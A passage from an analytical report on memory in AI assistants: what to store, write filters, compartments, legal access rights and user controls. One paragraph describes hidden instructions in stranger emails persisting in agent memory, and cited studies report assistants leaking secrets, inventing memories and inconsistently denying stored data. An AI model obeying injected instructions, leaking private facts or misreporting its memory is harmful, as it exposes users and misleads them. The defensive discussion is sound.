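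The table below uses the same structure but sets some boundaries differently. An assistant can keep a fact by default if one of the company's stated purposes covers it and disclosure would do little harm. "On request" means the user asked the assistant to remember the fact or agreed when it offered. The last level is for facts to leave out even if the user asks the assistant to remember them, because the potential harm is too great, there is a safer place to store them, or the decision belongs to someone else. Everything the assistant keeps must still pass the necessity test described earlier.

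| Kind of information | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format preferences, such as "short answers" | Keep by default | They help in almost every chat and reveal little |
| Facts about a project the user has named, including its budget | Keep by default, for that project | She would otherwise have to repeat pages of detail |
| Safety constraints, such as an allergy | On request, and the assistant should ask at once | Forgetting could injure her, but health data needs explicit consent |
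| Other health information | On request | A practical preference often works as well as a diagnosis |
| Income and debts | On request | Few tasks need them, and they show when she is under pressure |
| Emotional disclosures | On request, and the assistant should not offer | Moods pass, and a record of them is easy to exploit |
| Religious and political beliefs | On request | The GDPR protects them, and they encourage sycophancy |
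| Home town | On request | It improves local suggestions but helps to identify her |
| Names, birthdays and similar facts about other people | On request | They can be useful, but those people have not agreed |
| Facts about the user's children | On request, with as little detail as possible | A child can't judge the risk |
| Another person's health, beliefs or sex life | Never, unless that person agrees | The user can't consent for another adult |
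| A log of the user's movements | Never | It can reveal clinics and places of worship |
| Passwords, account numbers and government ID numbers | Never | A thief could use them, and a password manager is safer |
| Criminal record and immigration status | Never | Disclosure could cost her a job or her home |
| Inferences about the user | Never as facts | They may be wrong, and she may not know they exist |

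One of OpenAI's examples shows the benefit of keeping preferences and project facts. A diver asks what she needs to buy to control her flash automatically underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives her a generic checklist and leaves her to work out which parts fit together. With her camera, housing and flashes in memory, it names a compatible part. OpenAI chose a flattering example, but the notes about her equipment save her work and would do little harm if they leaked.

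Some of the "never" rules inconvenience users. A user applying for a visa may work on the application for months and need the assistant to know her immigration status each time. But she can reopen the same chat, which still contains it. Remembering criminal records is also legally restricted, because Article 10 of the GDPR allows a private company to process data about convictions only where the law specifically authorizes it.

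### Other people

Garimella found identifying information about other people in 5.8 percent of the memories. More than a quarter of the users had at least one such memory. The information included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behavior of former partners. He points out that these people never agreed to have it stored and have no way of knowing that it was.

He also writes that they cannot request deletion, but the GDPR gives the right of erasure to anyone whose data a company holds, whether or not they have an account. In practice, an ex-husband is unlikely to ask OpenAI to delete a note he doesn't know about, such as "her ex drinks too much", and OpenAI may struggle to find that note from his name. The company normally also has to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless that would take disproportionate effort. It can't realistically contact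 everyone its users mention, so it should store as little as possible about them.

Claude's default of remembering the people in a user's life is therefore too broad. An assistant that drafts a weekly report needs to know who receives it, so it can keep the manager's name with that project, but it doesn't need to remember the manager's divorce. Outside a project, it is often enough to store a person's relationship to the user. For example, an assistant helping to plan a weekend can use the fact that the user has a sister in York, but it doesn't need her full name.

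Some notes mention another person but mainly protect the user. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference ChatGPT should follow. The assistant can keep the instruction without recording what Stan did.

### Children

Parents often mention their children, and an assistant can use some of what they say. "Has a child who is learning to read" is enough for choosing bedtime books. A name, a school and a date of birth would make the child identifiable for years, in a record that she didn't create and may not discover until she is an adult. A parent can decide for her what the assistant keeps, but the assistant should ask for the least revealing version of the information. It should also give the note an expiry date, since "learning to read" will be out of date in two years.

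When a child uses the assistant herself, asking her permission to save something may have no legal effect. In the United States, COPPA generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. Under the GDPR, a service that relies on consent needs a parent's authorization for children under 16, though member states can lower that age to as low as 13. If a ten-year-old says "remember that everyone at school hates me", the assistant should respond to what she has said and save nothing.

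OpenAI lets parents manage some memory controls on linked teenagers' accounts. It is reasonable to let parents turn memory off for a fifteen-year-old. Letting them read the memories would give them much more power, because the teenager may have asked about her sexuality or about violence at home. A designer can let parents turn memory off without letting them read what it has saved.

Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report on a meeting at Stanford, treats COPPA and the American law on student records as only a baseline. According to the report, memory that moves between services is likely to need further safeguards, including limits on secondary use. For example, a tutoring app might reasonably receive a record of a child's progress in fractions, but it should not receive what she told the assistant about her parents.

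### Inferences

In one conversation Zannettou examined, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a sensible guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. Another user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

The Global Memory Workshop recommends strictly separating what users have stated from what a model has inferred, and letting users see and correct the inferences. One reason is that a stored inference can make a passing phase look like a lasting trait. Someone who asks about divorce law after a bad weekend may still be labeled "considering divorce" a year later.

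Labeling a saved guess about a user as an inference would help, but asking the user is better. If the assistant asks "Do you like Nirvana, or is this for someone else?" and the user says she likes the band, it can save her answer as a stated preference. If the question would be intrusive, as with "Are you considering divorce?", the assistant should drop the guess. Many harmless inferences do not need saving either, because the model can make them again. For example, it can tell from a single message that a user writes in French.

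This strict rule excludes much of what makes a synthesized profile attractive. If a user always picks the cheapest flight, a system could use that pattern to help her without asking her anything. But asking once whether price usually matters most to her would be little trouble, and the system could then rely on her answer instead of an inference.

### Four hard cases

If a user asking for a curry recipe mentions that she is allergic to peanuts, the assistant should leave peanuts out of the recipe and ask whether to remember the allergy. If she ignores the question, it should save nothing and check again the next time she asks about food. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy to explain why someone might turn on the setting that lets Claude remember sensitive topics. But that setting covers health, religion and politics together,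 so a user who only wants safe recipes has to allow notes on all three. Asking her about the allergy alone gives her a clearer choice.

Some people will want an assistant to remember more about their health than an allergy. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports on a traveler whose nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results the traveler had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. One anecdote doesn't show that this happens often, but it is a good reason not to put health in the "never" group.

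The second case is a user who told the assistant in March that she was thinking of killing herself and asks in June for help planning a holiday. The assistant should have responded to the danger in March without saving it as a memory. If it had saved the crisis, it might fill her holiday plans with warnings, and someone could use the note to manipulate her. The strongest reason to save it is that she might be in danger again and show only faint signs. The separate safety monitoring described earlier should handle that risk.

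The assistant should not ask for permission during the crisis, because someone in that state can't calmly judge what she wants stored for years. It also can't wait and ask her in June, because it would have to keep the fact until then. She has to bring it up herself. If she later says, "When I tell you I haven't slept for three nights, remind me to call my counselor", the assistant can save that instruction, which contains the help she wants and leaves out most of the history.

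In the third case, a user asks how to support a friend, Priya, who has bowel cancer, and a week later asks what to cook for her. A memory of the illness would help, but it would be a health record about Priya, and only Priya can give explicit consent to it. The assistant could offer to save "sometimes cooks low-fiber meals for a guest", which covers the cooking without naming her. The chat about Priya already contains her diagnosis, but a saved memory would be a second copy that the assistant could use in any later conversation.

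The answer changes if the user looks after her father, who has dementia, and needs help every day with his medicines, because the information is then essential. If her father is able to agree, or she has legal authority to decide for him, the company should let her set up a separate project for his care, with a record of who gave permission.

The last case is a user who wants the assistant to remember everything. She can fairly complain that following the table would make her repeat herself to avoid harms she may not fear. When Xu and colleagues interviewed 15 people, four wanted to keep all 15 categories out of memory, while another wanted the assistant to "get to know me a little bit".

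A user can agree to let the assistant save everything about herself in the "on request" group, and once she has chosen which topics it may save, it can stop asking each time. She can't agree on behalf of her friends. Data minimization also still applies after she consents, so the company needs a more specific purpose than "everything". For example, a user with a brain injury may rely on the assistant to tell her whom she met and what they agreed, which justifies a far fuller record than helping with a recipe does. The company can offer other users an export. If a user keeps a complete diary on her own computer for personal use, the GDPR's household exemption applies to her.

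### Do fixed categories miss the context?

Any list of categories will sometimes lead an assistant to keep or leave out the wrong information. Xu and colleagues interviewed a user who wrote fiction and wanted the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. A filter could correctly detect trauma and still wrongly leave it out, because the trauma was invented. Even the researchers disagreed about whether a severe workplace injury counted as an adverse life event. Partly because of such cases, they argue against turning their 15 categories into a fixed regulatory list.

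The alternative is to let the model decide in context whether to save each remark. ChatGPT does roughly this when it saves whatever seems useful, and it has saved psychiatric prescriptions and a database password. Users also can't predict what will be saved when the model decides case by case. If a user knows that the assistant never saves a mood unless she asks, she can talk about a bad week without wondering what it will remember later.

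Categories work better as defaults that the user can override. The novelist can tell the assistant that a project is fiction, and her character's past then counts as a project fact in the table. Someone who keeps health information out of memory can still let the assistant remember an allergy. Xu and colleagues built a tool that blocks the categories a user chooses and lets her make exceptions. They also suggest that companies publish the definition of each category with examples of borderline cases, so that users can see in advance how a remark will be classified.

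Users can usually fix a missing memory more easily than one that should not have been saved. If the assistant fails to save the name of the hero in a user's novel, she notices in the next chat and types it again. But if it wrongly saves that she is looking for a new job, she may find out only when the assistant mentions it while she is sharing her screen with her manager. Safety constraints are the exception, because failing to save one can be the more dangerous mistake.

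## Filtering what is stored and limiting where it is used

A company's list of what to keep and what to leave out protects users only if software applies it. A write filter blocks information that shouldn't be stored before it enters memory. A compartment is a part of memory that the assistant can use only in one context, such as a single project. For example, a write filter can keep a user's job search out of memory altogether, while a compartment can let the assistant remember the search without using it in the chat where she drafts an email to her manager.

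A company could instead store everything and filter only when a question arrives. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that this approach failed as irrelevant material accumulated, because a late filter can choose only among the items a search has retrieved. With eight distracting documents for every useful one, a system with no filter answered 32 percent of pharmacology questions correctly, while one that filtered before storage answered 96.6 percent correctly. That filter judged reference documents by their source and novelty, so the result concerns accuracy, not privacy. Filtering before storage also protects privacy, because a thief can't steal facts the company never stored.

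### How FENCE works

Xu and colleagues turned their 15 categories of things people want forgotten into a write filter called FENCE. It works in five steps:

1. The user chooses which categories to keep out of memory. All 15 are on at the start, and she can switch off any she doesn't need.
2. When she sends a message, a language model on the local machine, Qwen3.5-9B, decides separately for each category whether the message belongs to it.
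3. The software compares the result with her choices. A single match keeps the whole conversation out of memory.
4. A banner above the message box names the categories it found.
5. The assistant answers as usual, with the full conversation available to it.

If a user describes a recent breakup and asks whether she should see a doctor, FENCE detects emotional vulnerability, a romantic relationship and a health concern. The assistant can use all of this to advise her without storing any of it in memory.

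Every conversation is in one of three states.

| State | Can it enter memory? | What happens to the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing, the default after a match | No | FENCE deletes it after 24 hours, or after three days or a week if the user prefers |
| Protected | No | It stays in her history |
| Normal | Yes | It stays in her history |

A user can change a vanishing chat to protected or normal, and a protected chat to normal. Deleting a chat goes further than keeping it out of memory, and Xu and colleagues chose deletion partly because people worried that others using their account would see the conversation. But a user who asks about a custody case and overlooks the banner could lose the advice the next day. Protected would be a safer default if the company also set a later deletion date.

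FENCE runs its classifier locally but sends the conversation to Google's Gemini to generate the answer, so the user's words still leave her machine. Xu and colleagues say FENCE does not address model training, access by the provider's staff or breaches of its servers. The categories a user chooses to protect can also reveal something about her to the company, for example if she protects only sexual information. Turning on every category by default reduces that problem.

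### The errors in 1,000 conversations

Xu and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,300 messages, some synthetic and some from real chat logs. Three researchers judged whether each message fit each of the 15 categories, and the majority view counted as correct. Qwen3.5-9B found 81.7 percent of the true matches. Of the matches it reported, 68.2 percent were correct.

The published figures also show how often a model raises a false alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the true matches a model finds and the non-matches it correctly leaves alone. For Qwen3.5-9B it was 0.886, so the second share is

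2 × 0.886 − 0.817 = 0.955

and the model wrongly flags about 4.5 percent of non-matches.

Consider a hypothetical user with 1,000 conversations, 100 of which contain something she wants kept out of memory. If Qwen3.5-9B did as well on a whole conversation as it did on one category in one message, it would miss about 18 sensitive conversations (100 × 0.183) and wrongly exclude about 40 harmless ones (900 × 0.045).

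| Model | Sensitive conversations that slip through | Harmless conversations excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 108 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 50 |

Even if the filter misses a conversation, the assistant may not save anything from it. The larger models miss far fewer conversations, but they run on a provider's servers. That matters little for ChatGPT or Claude because the companies behind them already receive every message, so those companies have no good reason to use a weaker filter.

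The balance between missed and wrongly excluded conversations depends on how much a user confides. If only 20 of the 1,000 conversations were sensitive, Qwen3.5-9B would miss about four of them and wrongly exclude about 44 others, so nearly three quarters of the conversations it flagged would be harmless.

In real conversations, the chance of an error also depends on the number of messages. The filter has five chances to catch a divorce that a user mentions in five messages, but it also has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long, harmless chat. Under FENCE's rule, one false alarm is enough to exclude everything.

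A better model would not remove all of these errors. The three researchers disagreed on about 7 percent of the decisions, and on those, Gemini 3.8 Flash's balanced accuracy fell from 97 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The designer also has to decide whether it is worse to store too much or too little. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the right threshold depends on the application. A medical agent must not overlook a drug allergy, while some gaps are acceptable in a casual chat assistant. A strict privacy filter makes it more likely that an allergy will be missed, because the filter is meant to catch health information. Asking the user about safety constraints right away avoids this.

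### FENCE against cleaning up afterwards

Xu and colleagues also compared FENCE with the usual arrangement, in which the assistant saves information and the user removes it later. Fifteen people each tried both versions in sessions of about an hour. The researchers gave each participant a fictional scenario based on something that person had once wanted an assistant to forget.

In the ordinary version, only three of the 15 people found the memory settings without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which leaves the saved memory in place in many products.

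Twelve people found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand, with the median score rising from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5. Median trust rose from 3 to 4 out of 5, and usability from 5.75 to 6.25 out of 7. Reported effort fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants had some cleaning up taken off their hands with FENCE, but they had to think about categories instead.

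These ratings come from a small group of English-speaking Americans who all already wanted some things forgotten, and they were rating a system the researchers had built. Xu and colleagues point out that participants did not feel the stronger protection made the assistant less useful. An hour is too short to find that out, because the drawback of excluding a conversation appears weeks later, when the user has to explain something again.

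### One message or the whole conversation

Excluding a whole conversation from memory protects remarks that are sensitive only in context. If a user writes that she has bipolar disorder and then asks, "Should I tell my manager before the Leeds trip?", a filter that checks each message separately would not flag the second. But a memory that she is "deciding what to tell her manager" would still hint at what she disclosed in the first. Users can also easily understand the rule that nothing from an excluded chat will come up again.

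The rule works badly for long chats. One participant said that some of their conversations held months or years of unrelated material, so excluding all of it over one remark was "not ideal". In the example above, Qwen3.5-9B correctly flags about 82 sensitive conversations. If half of them also contain one harmless fact worth keeping, a conversation filter loses 41 useful facts, plus any in the 40 conversations flagged by mistake. A message filter would keep most of them. A sensible compromise is to exclude the whole chat if it is short, and only the messages around the match if it is long.

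A filter can also work on individual words. *MemPrivacy*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes a small model on the user's device that finds sensitive words and replaces each with a labeled placeholder, such as EMAIL_1, before the text leaves the device. The company's servers store and process the placeholder, and the device puts the real email address back into the answer. The user can set how sensitive a detail must be before the software hides it. Across several memory systems, the method lowered performance by at most 1.6 percent.

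Placeholders work well for details that the model only has to copy, such as an address or an account number. They work less well for a diagnosis, because a model that receives only a placeholder for "celiac disease" lacks the information to suggest safe foods. Placeholders also limit who can read a fact but not how long the assistant keeps it, so the company still needs a purpose for storing it and a date for deleting it.

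A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot catch a secret spread over several. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions an appointment date in one chat and a booking code in another. In a third chat, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. Each fact looks harmless, but together they reveal when and where she is going to counseling.

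Yang and colleagues built 288 such cases and ran them through six memory systems. They then gave the assistant an ordinary task that did not require the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a leak if at least two of three answers revealed the complete secret. The leak rate was 5.9 to 13.9 percent, depending on the memory system, and 22.9 percent when the model received the full chat history instead. Every case contained a secret by design, so everyday rates should be much lower.

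They also removed the clues that connected the facts, such as a shared code, from some of the cases. Removing them could change whether the assistant revealed the secret, even though the date, place and service were still visible. A company should therefore check each new memory on its own and, from time to time, check stored memories in combination.

### Choosing the default

Most people never change a setting, so the default decides what an assistant remembers about them.

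| Default | What the assistant saves if the user does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Nothing | She has to repeat even her allergy |
| Ask each time | Nothing until she agrees | Frequent questions teach her to agree without reading |
| Automatic with filters | Whatever passes the filter | The filter makes mistakes |
| Automatic, with temporary chats available | Anything from her regular chats | She has to foresee what she will say |

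Leaving memory off is the easiest choice to defend under the GDPR's rule on default settings. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT for Healthcare with its newer memory system, which an administrator has to make available. In a consumer assistant, leaving memory off means losing a lot of harmless convenience.

Asking users to approve every new memory would soon become a nuisance. Zannettou found about one new memory for every eleven messages in chats that produced any, so the assistant would ask about four questions in a 44-message chat. People are more likely to read a question if the assistant asks only about facts that need explicit consent.

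Claude saves memories automatically but filters out sensitive topics. The first time the filter blocks a memory, Claude shows a notice that lets the user allow such topics. If she does, Claude shows another notice each time it saves a memory about one. Older versions of the mobile app can't show this second notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive memories there. Other companies should also save sensitive memories only when they can notify the user, because she can't object to a memory she doesn't know about.

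Anthropic also uses a filter that needs no classifier. Once Claude has used a person's linked financial accounts in a chat, it is supposed to save nothing from that chat. Software can apply a rule about the source of information more reliably than one about its meaning. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend filtering everything before it enters memory, including documents and data from connected apps as well as what the user types.

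Temporary chats offer only partial protection. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT creates no memories from these chats, but it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and ChatGPT can create memories from it, even if it began without personalization.

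Claude has incognito chats, which stay out of the history, and a switch that turns memory off for one chat. A chat with memory off remains in the history, and Claude can still find it when searching past conversations. The user has to choose either option before her first message.

That timing is a serious flaw, because people often notice only afterwards that they have shared too much. Some people Xu and colleagues surveyed had not thought about storage while typing, and others learned later that the assistant had kept what they told it. One participant in the FENCE study described rambling to an assistant late at night, half awake. Someone in that state won't look for the temporary chat button. ChatGPT lets users lock a chat partway through, which stops new messages from personalizing other chats, but ChatGPT keeps what it had already remembered.

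The best default for a consumer assistant is probably to save low-risk facts automatically when they serve a stated purpose, filter the rest, and ask the user when a safety constraint comes up. Temporary chats also help people who plan ahead. Because the filter will miss some facts it should have caught, the assistant should also let users exclude a chat from memory after it ends.

### Dividing memory into compartments

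Even after filtering, an assistant can use a stored fact in the wrong context. Spain's AEPD describes a range of ways to organize an agent's memory. At one end, a single store holds everything about everyone, and the agent decides what to use each time. At the other, the organization divides memory by purpose, then by case, and then by the user involved in each case.

If an insurer's staff use one agent with a single memory store for both claims and marketing, the agent might use a customer's injury claim to write her a sales letter, or send details from one claim to a repair firm working on another. The AEPD also warns that a password supplied for one purpose should not be available when a different task requires one. If the memory were fully divided, an employee handling a claim could access only that claim and company-wide rules.

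The AEPD would also keep employees' personal memories out of certain decisions. If an employee tells the agent that he finds a customer tiresome, that remark should not affect whether the customer gets a refund.

Memory compartments can be separated physically, in different databases, or logically, by software that blocks access between them. A looser method labels each entry and relies on the search to filter by label. Telling the assistant to ignore other compartments does not block access to them.

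Projects are the closest thing to compartments in consumer assistants. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two settings. With default memory on a personal account, chats inside and outside the project can draw on each other. With project-only memory, a project's chats can use one another but not the user's saved memories or any chat outside the project, and outside chats can't use anything in the project. Claude's projects also share with the rest of memory unless the user turns this sharing off.

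Suppose an assistant's general memory records that a user has a peanut allergy, and she has one project for her wedding and another for her job search. She asks for a menu in the wedding project, and in an ordinary chat she asks for help with an email to her manager.

| Arrangement | Wedding menu | Email to her manager |
|---|---|---|
| One shared store, or projects with default memory | Leaves out peanuts | Might mention the job search |
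| Project-only memory | Might include peanuts | Cannot draw on the job search |
| Projects that can read shared safety notes but pass nothing out | Leaves out peanuts | Cannot draw on the job search |

The last arrangement is the best of the three, but neither company's help pages describe a setting for it. In ChatGPT, the user can get close by writing her allergy into the wedding project's instructions, though she has to remember to do so. She also has to set each project to project-only memory separately, because OpenAI has no switch that does this for all of them. And she has to discuss her job search only inside its project, since a remark about it in an ordinary chat goes into her general memory.

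OpenAI requires project-only memory in all shared projects, so a colleague who joins one can't get answers that draw on the user's private memories. The setting stays in place even after everyone else has left.

A user can change the memory setting on her own projects later. When she switches one to project-only, OpenAI removes the project's information from the memory used elsewhere, though this may take a few hours. OpenAI can therefore trace what came from a group of chats and remove it, which a user needs when she realizes afterward that she shared too much.

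Where a designer draws the boundaries between compartments matters as much as how firm they are. In the CIMemories test, a compartment for "finance" would not have stopped GPT-5 from telling a financial aid office too much. A compartment for the financial aid application alone would contain only what the user had supplied for it. Narrow compartments should also make it harder for an assistant to combine clues from different chats, although Yang and colleagues did not test this. However, a user with ten small projects may have to explain her job in each one.

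### Logs and risky tasks

Logs can undo this separation. If one language model serves every compartment and records each prompt and answer, its log brings together everything the company has kept apart. The AEPD recommends that a shared component record only the source and type of each request. Each task can then keep its own log of the content, with its own rules and end date. The AEPD accepts that companies need logs to investigate attacks and errors, but warns that detailed records of users can become a form of surveillance.

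It also recommends regularly searching long-term memory for harmful content and for login details that nobody needs any more. Each search gives the company another chance to catch what the write filter missed.

The AEPD suggests switching storage off for some tasks, or even for a single high-risk step. When an agent reads an email from a stranger, for instance, the email may contain hidden instructions for the agent. If the agent can write to memory during that step, the instructions may persist and affect later tasks. With storage off, the instructions and any information in the email about other people are gone when the task ends. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* likewise advises disabling, encrypting or purging memory that a system no longer needs, so that later sessions cannot reuse dangerous queries or private data.

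## Letting users inspect and correct what is kept

A write filter misses some sensitive remarks and can't check whether a memory is true. The user often can, but only if she can see the memory. European and Californian law give her rights to see and correct what a company holds about her, and assistants' settings pages let her do some of this.

### Rights to see, correct and move data

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a user can ask a company whether it holds data about her and get a copy, normally for free. The company must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it will be kept, and where it came from if she did not supply it. The company has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. If her employer supplies the assistant, she usually has to ask the employer.

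Article 16 of the GDPR lets a user correct inaccurate data and add to data that is misleading because it is incomplete. For example, the memory "Prefers saving to paying off debt" might need the words "while changing jobs". The chat that produced a wrong memory may not need correcting, because it accurately records what the user typed. Article 18 lets the user demand that the company stop using a disputed memory while it checks whether the memory is accurate.

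Inferences are harder to correct than facts. A user can show that "has two cats" is false, but if she disputes "seems anxious about money", the company may reply that it accurately recorded the system's judgment. She can still add a statement of her own. If the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, she can also object to the company keeping the inference at all, which may be quicker than disputing its accuracy.

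Article 20, on portability, lets a user take her data to another service in a machine-readable format. It applies only to data she provided, which European regulators read as including records of her activity but not a company's inferences from them. It also applies only where the company relies on consent or a contract to process the data. A company that bases a background profile on legitimate interests therefore has to show it to her but doesn't have to make it portable. The Global Memory Workshop found that the technical means to make portability rights useful do not yet exist at scale. It recommends export formats that preserve the meaning of memories, with their origin and date, instead of raw logs.

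California gives residents the right to know, correct and delete what larger businesses hold about them, and a business normally has 45 days to respond. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that the right to know covers inferences a business generates internally, even from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal a trade secret, such as the method that produced the inference.

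### Whether a summary is enough

A readable summary does not satisfy the right of access if it leaves things out. In 2014, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the EU Court of Justice accepted a full, intelligible summary (YS, C-141/12). It set a stricter standard in F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde (C-487/21, 2023), after a credit agency answered a man's request with a summary of his data. The Court held that a copy must faithfully and intelligibly reproduce all the personal data. If someone needs extracts from documents or databases to exercise their rights, the company must provide those too.

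ChatGPT's high-level memory summary therefore can't serve as the full copy. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. These omissions don't put OpenAI in breach, because it can answer a formal request separately.

Even a complete copy of a user's data doesn't help her if she can't read it. Embeddings of her chats, for example, are long lists of numbers. The company should send the text they represent, along with the current version of any profile it has synthesized about her.

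### The controls in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Users can correct ChatGPT's memory summary by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and correcting it. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the original source in place. People who still have the older list of saved memories can edit them one by one, and some plans include a version history.

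ChatGPT may also show "Sources" below an answer, listing which past chat, saved memory, instruction, file or email contributed to it. This is probably the most useful of the controls, because a user sees the memory when it affects her. If an answer about running shoes lists an old chat about her knee, she can open the chat or mark it as not relevant. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped a response, so an answer without sources may still have drawn on memory.

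Gemini's summary is under Settings, then Personal Intelligence. A user can edit the text directly or type an instruction to change it. After Ellis typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats", Gemini could no longer report how many cats she had, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats. Google's support page lists the feature as available only to paying users in the United States, but Ellis opened it on a free account in another country.

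In Claude, a user can check the list of topics and the visible search steps described earlier. All three companies also offer a data export, separate from the memory page. OpenAI's help page on memory doesn't mention its export, which lets users download their chats.

Users can also correct an assistant by telling it that it is wrong. *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined six chatbot services between November 2024 and January 2025 and concluded that control through ordinary language is flexible but often ambiguous. "Forget about my ex" could mean deleting a memory, keeping it but not using it, or changing the subject. An assistant should reply with the exact entry it changed and a link to it.

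### Why asking the assistant is not proof

Users can't reliably find out what is or isn't stored by asking "What do you remember about me?", because the model can answer only from the memories the application puts in the prompt. If the application searches for memories that match the question, one this general may match few of them. The model may then leave out some of what it received or decline to repeat something sensitive. It can also invent a memory, or present a guess from the current chat as something it had stored.

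Jarin and colleagues also used their 83 personal details to measure how much each way of checking the memory reveals. They deleted the chats but not the memory, then read the visible memory page, asked the general question, and asked about each detail separately. The details were unusual, so an assistant was unlikely to guess them. These counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | One question per detail | Found by any method |
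|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

On average, separate questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the 83 details than the memory page did, and 19 points more than the general question did. The separate questions still missed some details. For Claude, they and the memory page each revealed 21 of the 26 details found in total. Copilot denied having a user's birth date when asked directly, then gave it in response to a different prompt.

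The test used free accounts and predates Gemini's summary and Claude's setting for sensitive topics, so the figures don't describe today's products. The finding that no single method was complete is more likely to still hold.

### How to check one's own memory

A user can get closer to the truth by comparing three records.

1. **Read the summary.** She opens the memory page and copies the text into a dated note. If she uses projects with separate memories, she checks those as well.
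2. **Ask the assistant.** In a new chat, she asks the general question and then asks about the subjects she cares about, such as health, money, work and family. Her questions shouldn't contain the answer. "Is there anything I can't eat?" is a better test than "Do you remember my peanut allergy?" In ChatGPT she can use a temporary chat with personalization on, which can draw on existing memories but creates no new ones.
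3. **Request the export.** She downloads her data and searches it for the same subjects. If it contains chats but no memories or profile, she can make an access request that names them, and ask for inferences and their sources too.
4. **Compare the three.** She looks for facts that appear in one record and not in another.

Suppose she finds these differences:

| What she finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
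|---|---|---|
| The summary has "training for a marathon", but no chat mentions one | An inference, or a fact from a file or connected app | Look for the source, then correct the entry |
| The assistant mentions her sister in York, but the summary doesn't | The summary left it out, or the assistant used an old chat | Search the export for "York" |
| The assistant says she is a nurse, and no record supports it | The model made it up, or the export is incomplete | Ask again in a new chat, then make an access request |
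| An old chat mentions her debts, but the summary and the answers don't | The assistant isn't using the chat now but may find it later | Decide whether to keep the chat |

OpenAI says updates can take time to spread, so after making corrections she should wait a few days and ask again in a new chat. She should also store the export safely or delete it, since it holds years of conversations in one file. If the three records agree, a hidden memory is less likely, but the check can't rule one out because all three come from the same company.

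### What people think an assistant stores

Few people would think to inspect or correct an assistant's memory, partly because many don't know how it works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27. Some believed that memory lasts only as long as the chat window. Others thought the company was retraining the model on their conversations. A third group said the system chooses and summarizes facts, which is roughly right. Several people, including some with technical backgrounds, said they didn't know. The first belief is the riskiest, because someone who thinks that closing a chat erases it has no reason to look for a memory page.

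*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied how personal information affects software that ChatGPT helps to write. Of its 20 participants, 15 knew that information could carry over between chats, but only 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. The 14 who had saved memories read through them and found them generally accurate, though several noticed entries that were outdated or came from a one-off request.

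People often don't use the privacy controls they know about. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. About 47 percent knew they could export their chats, and 29 percent knew they could opt out of model training, but only 7 percent had opted out. On average, people had taken 1.4 of eight steps to protect their privacy. The survey didn't ask about memory pages, which may be even less familiar than the option to delete a chat.

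### Whether seeing memory builds trust

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, found that people were more curious than upset when shown what an AI had inferred about them, a disclosure that companies may fear will drive users away. Their tool drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories and linked each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences, with an average comfort of 4 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one.

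Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, which scored 1.7 for comfort, than with intrusive inferences they expected, which scored 3.2. Some inferences were wrong, as when the tool treated a detail in a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the user, and for these correction is enough. Others were accurate, but people saw no reason for the system to have them, so users also need a way to restrict or remove true statements. The participants had agreed to let a tool analyze their chats, so other people may be less comfortable. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, not from ChatGPT's stored profile.

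Visible memory may also make people trust an assistant more. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot study in which hidden memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot, while visible memory raised it. Greater trust is useful only if it is warranted. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment with 80 people in which a chart of a chatbot's personality traits raised average trust from 5.13 to 5.60 without making people more confident that they could predict its behavior. The chart did not show memory, but a tidy memory summary could reassure people in the same way while omitting much of what the assistant has stored. An incomplete memory page should therefore include a prominent notice that it is incomplete.

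### If few people look

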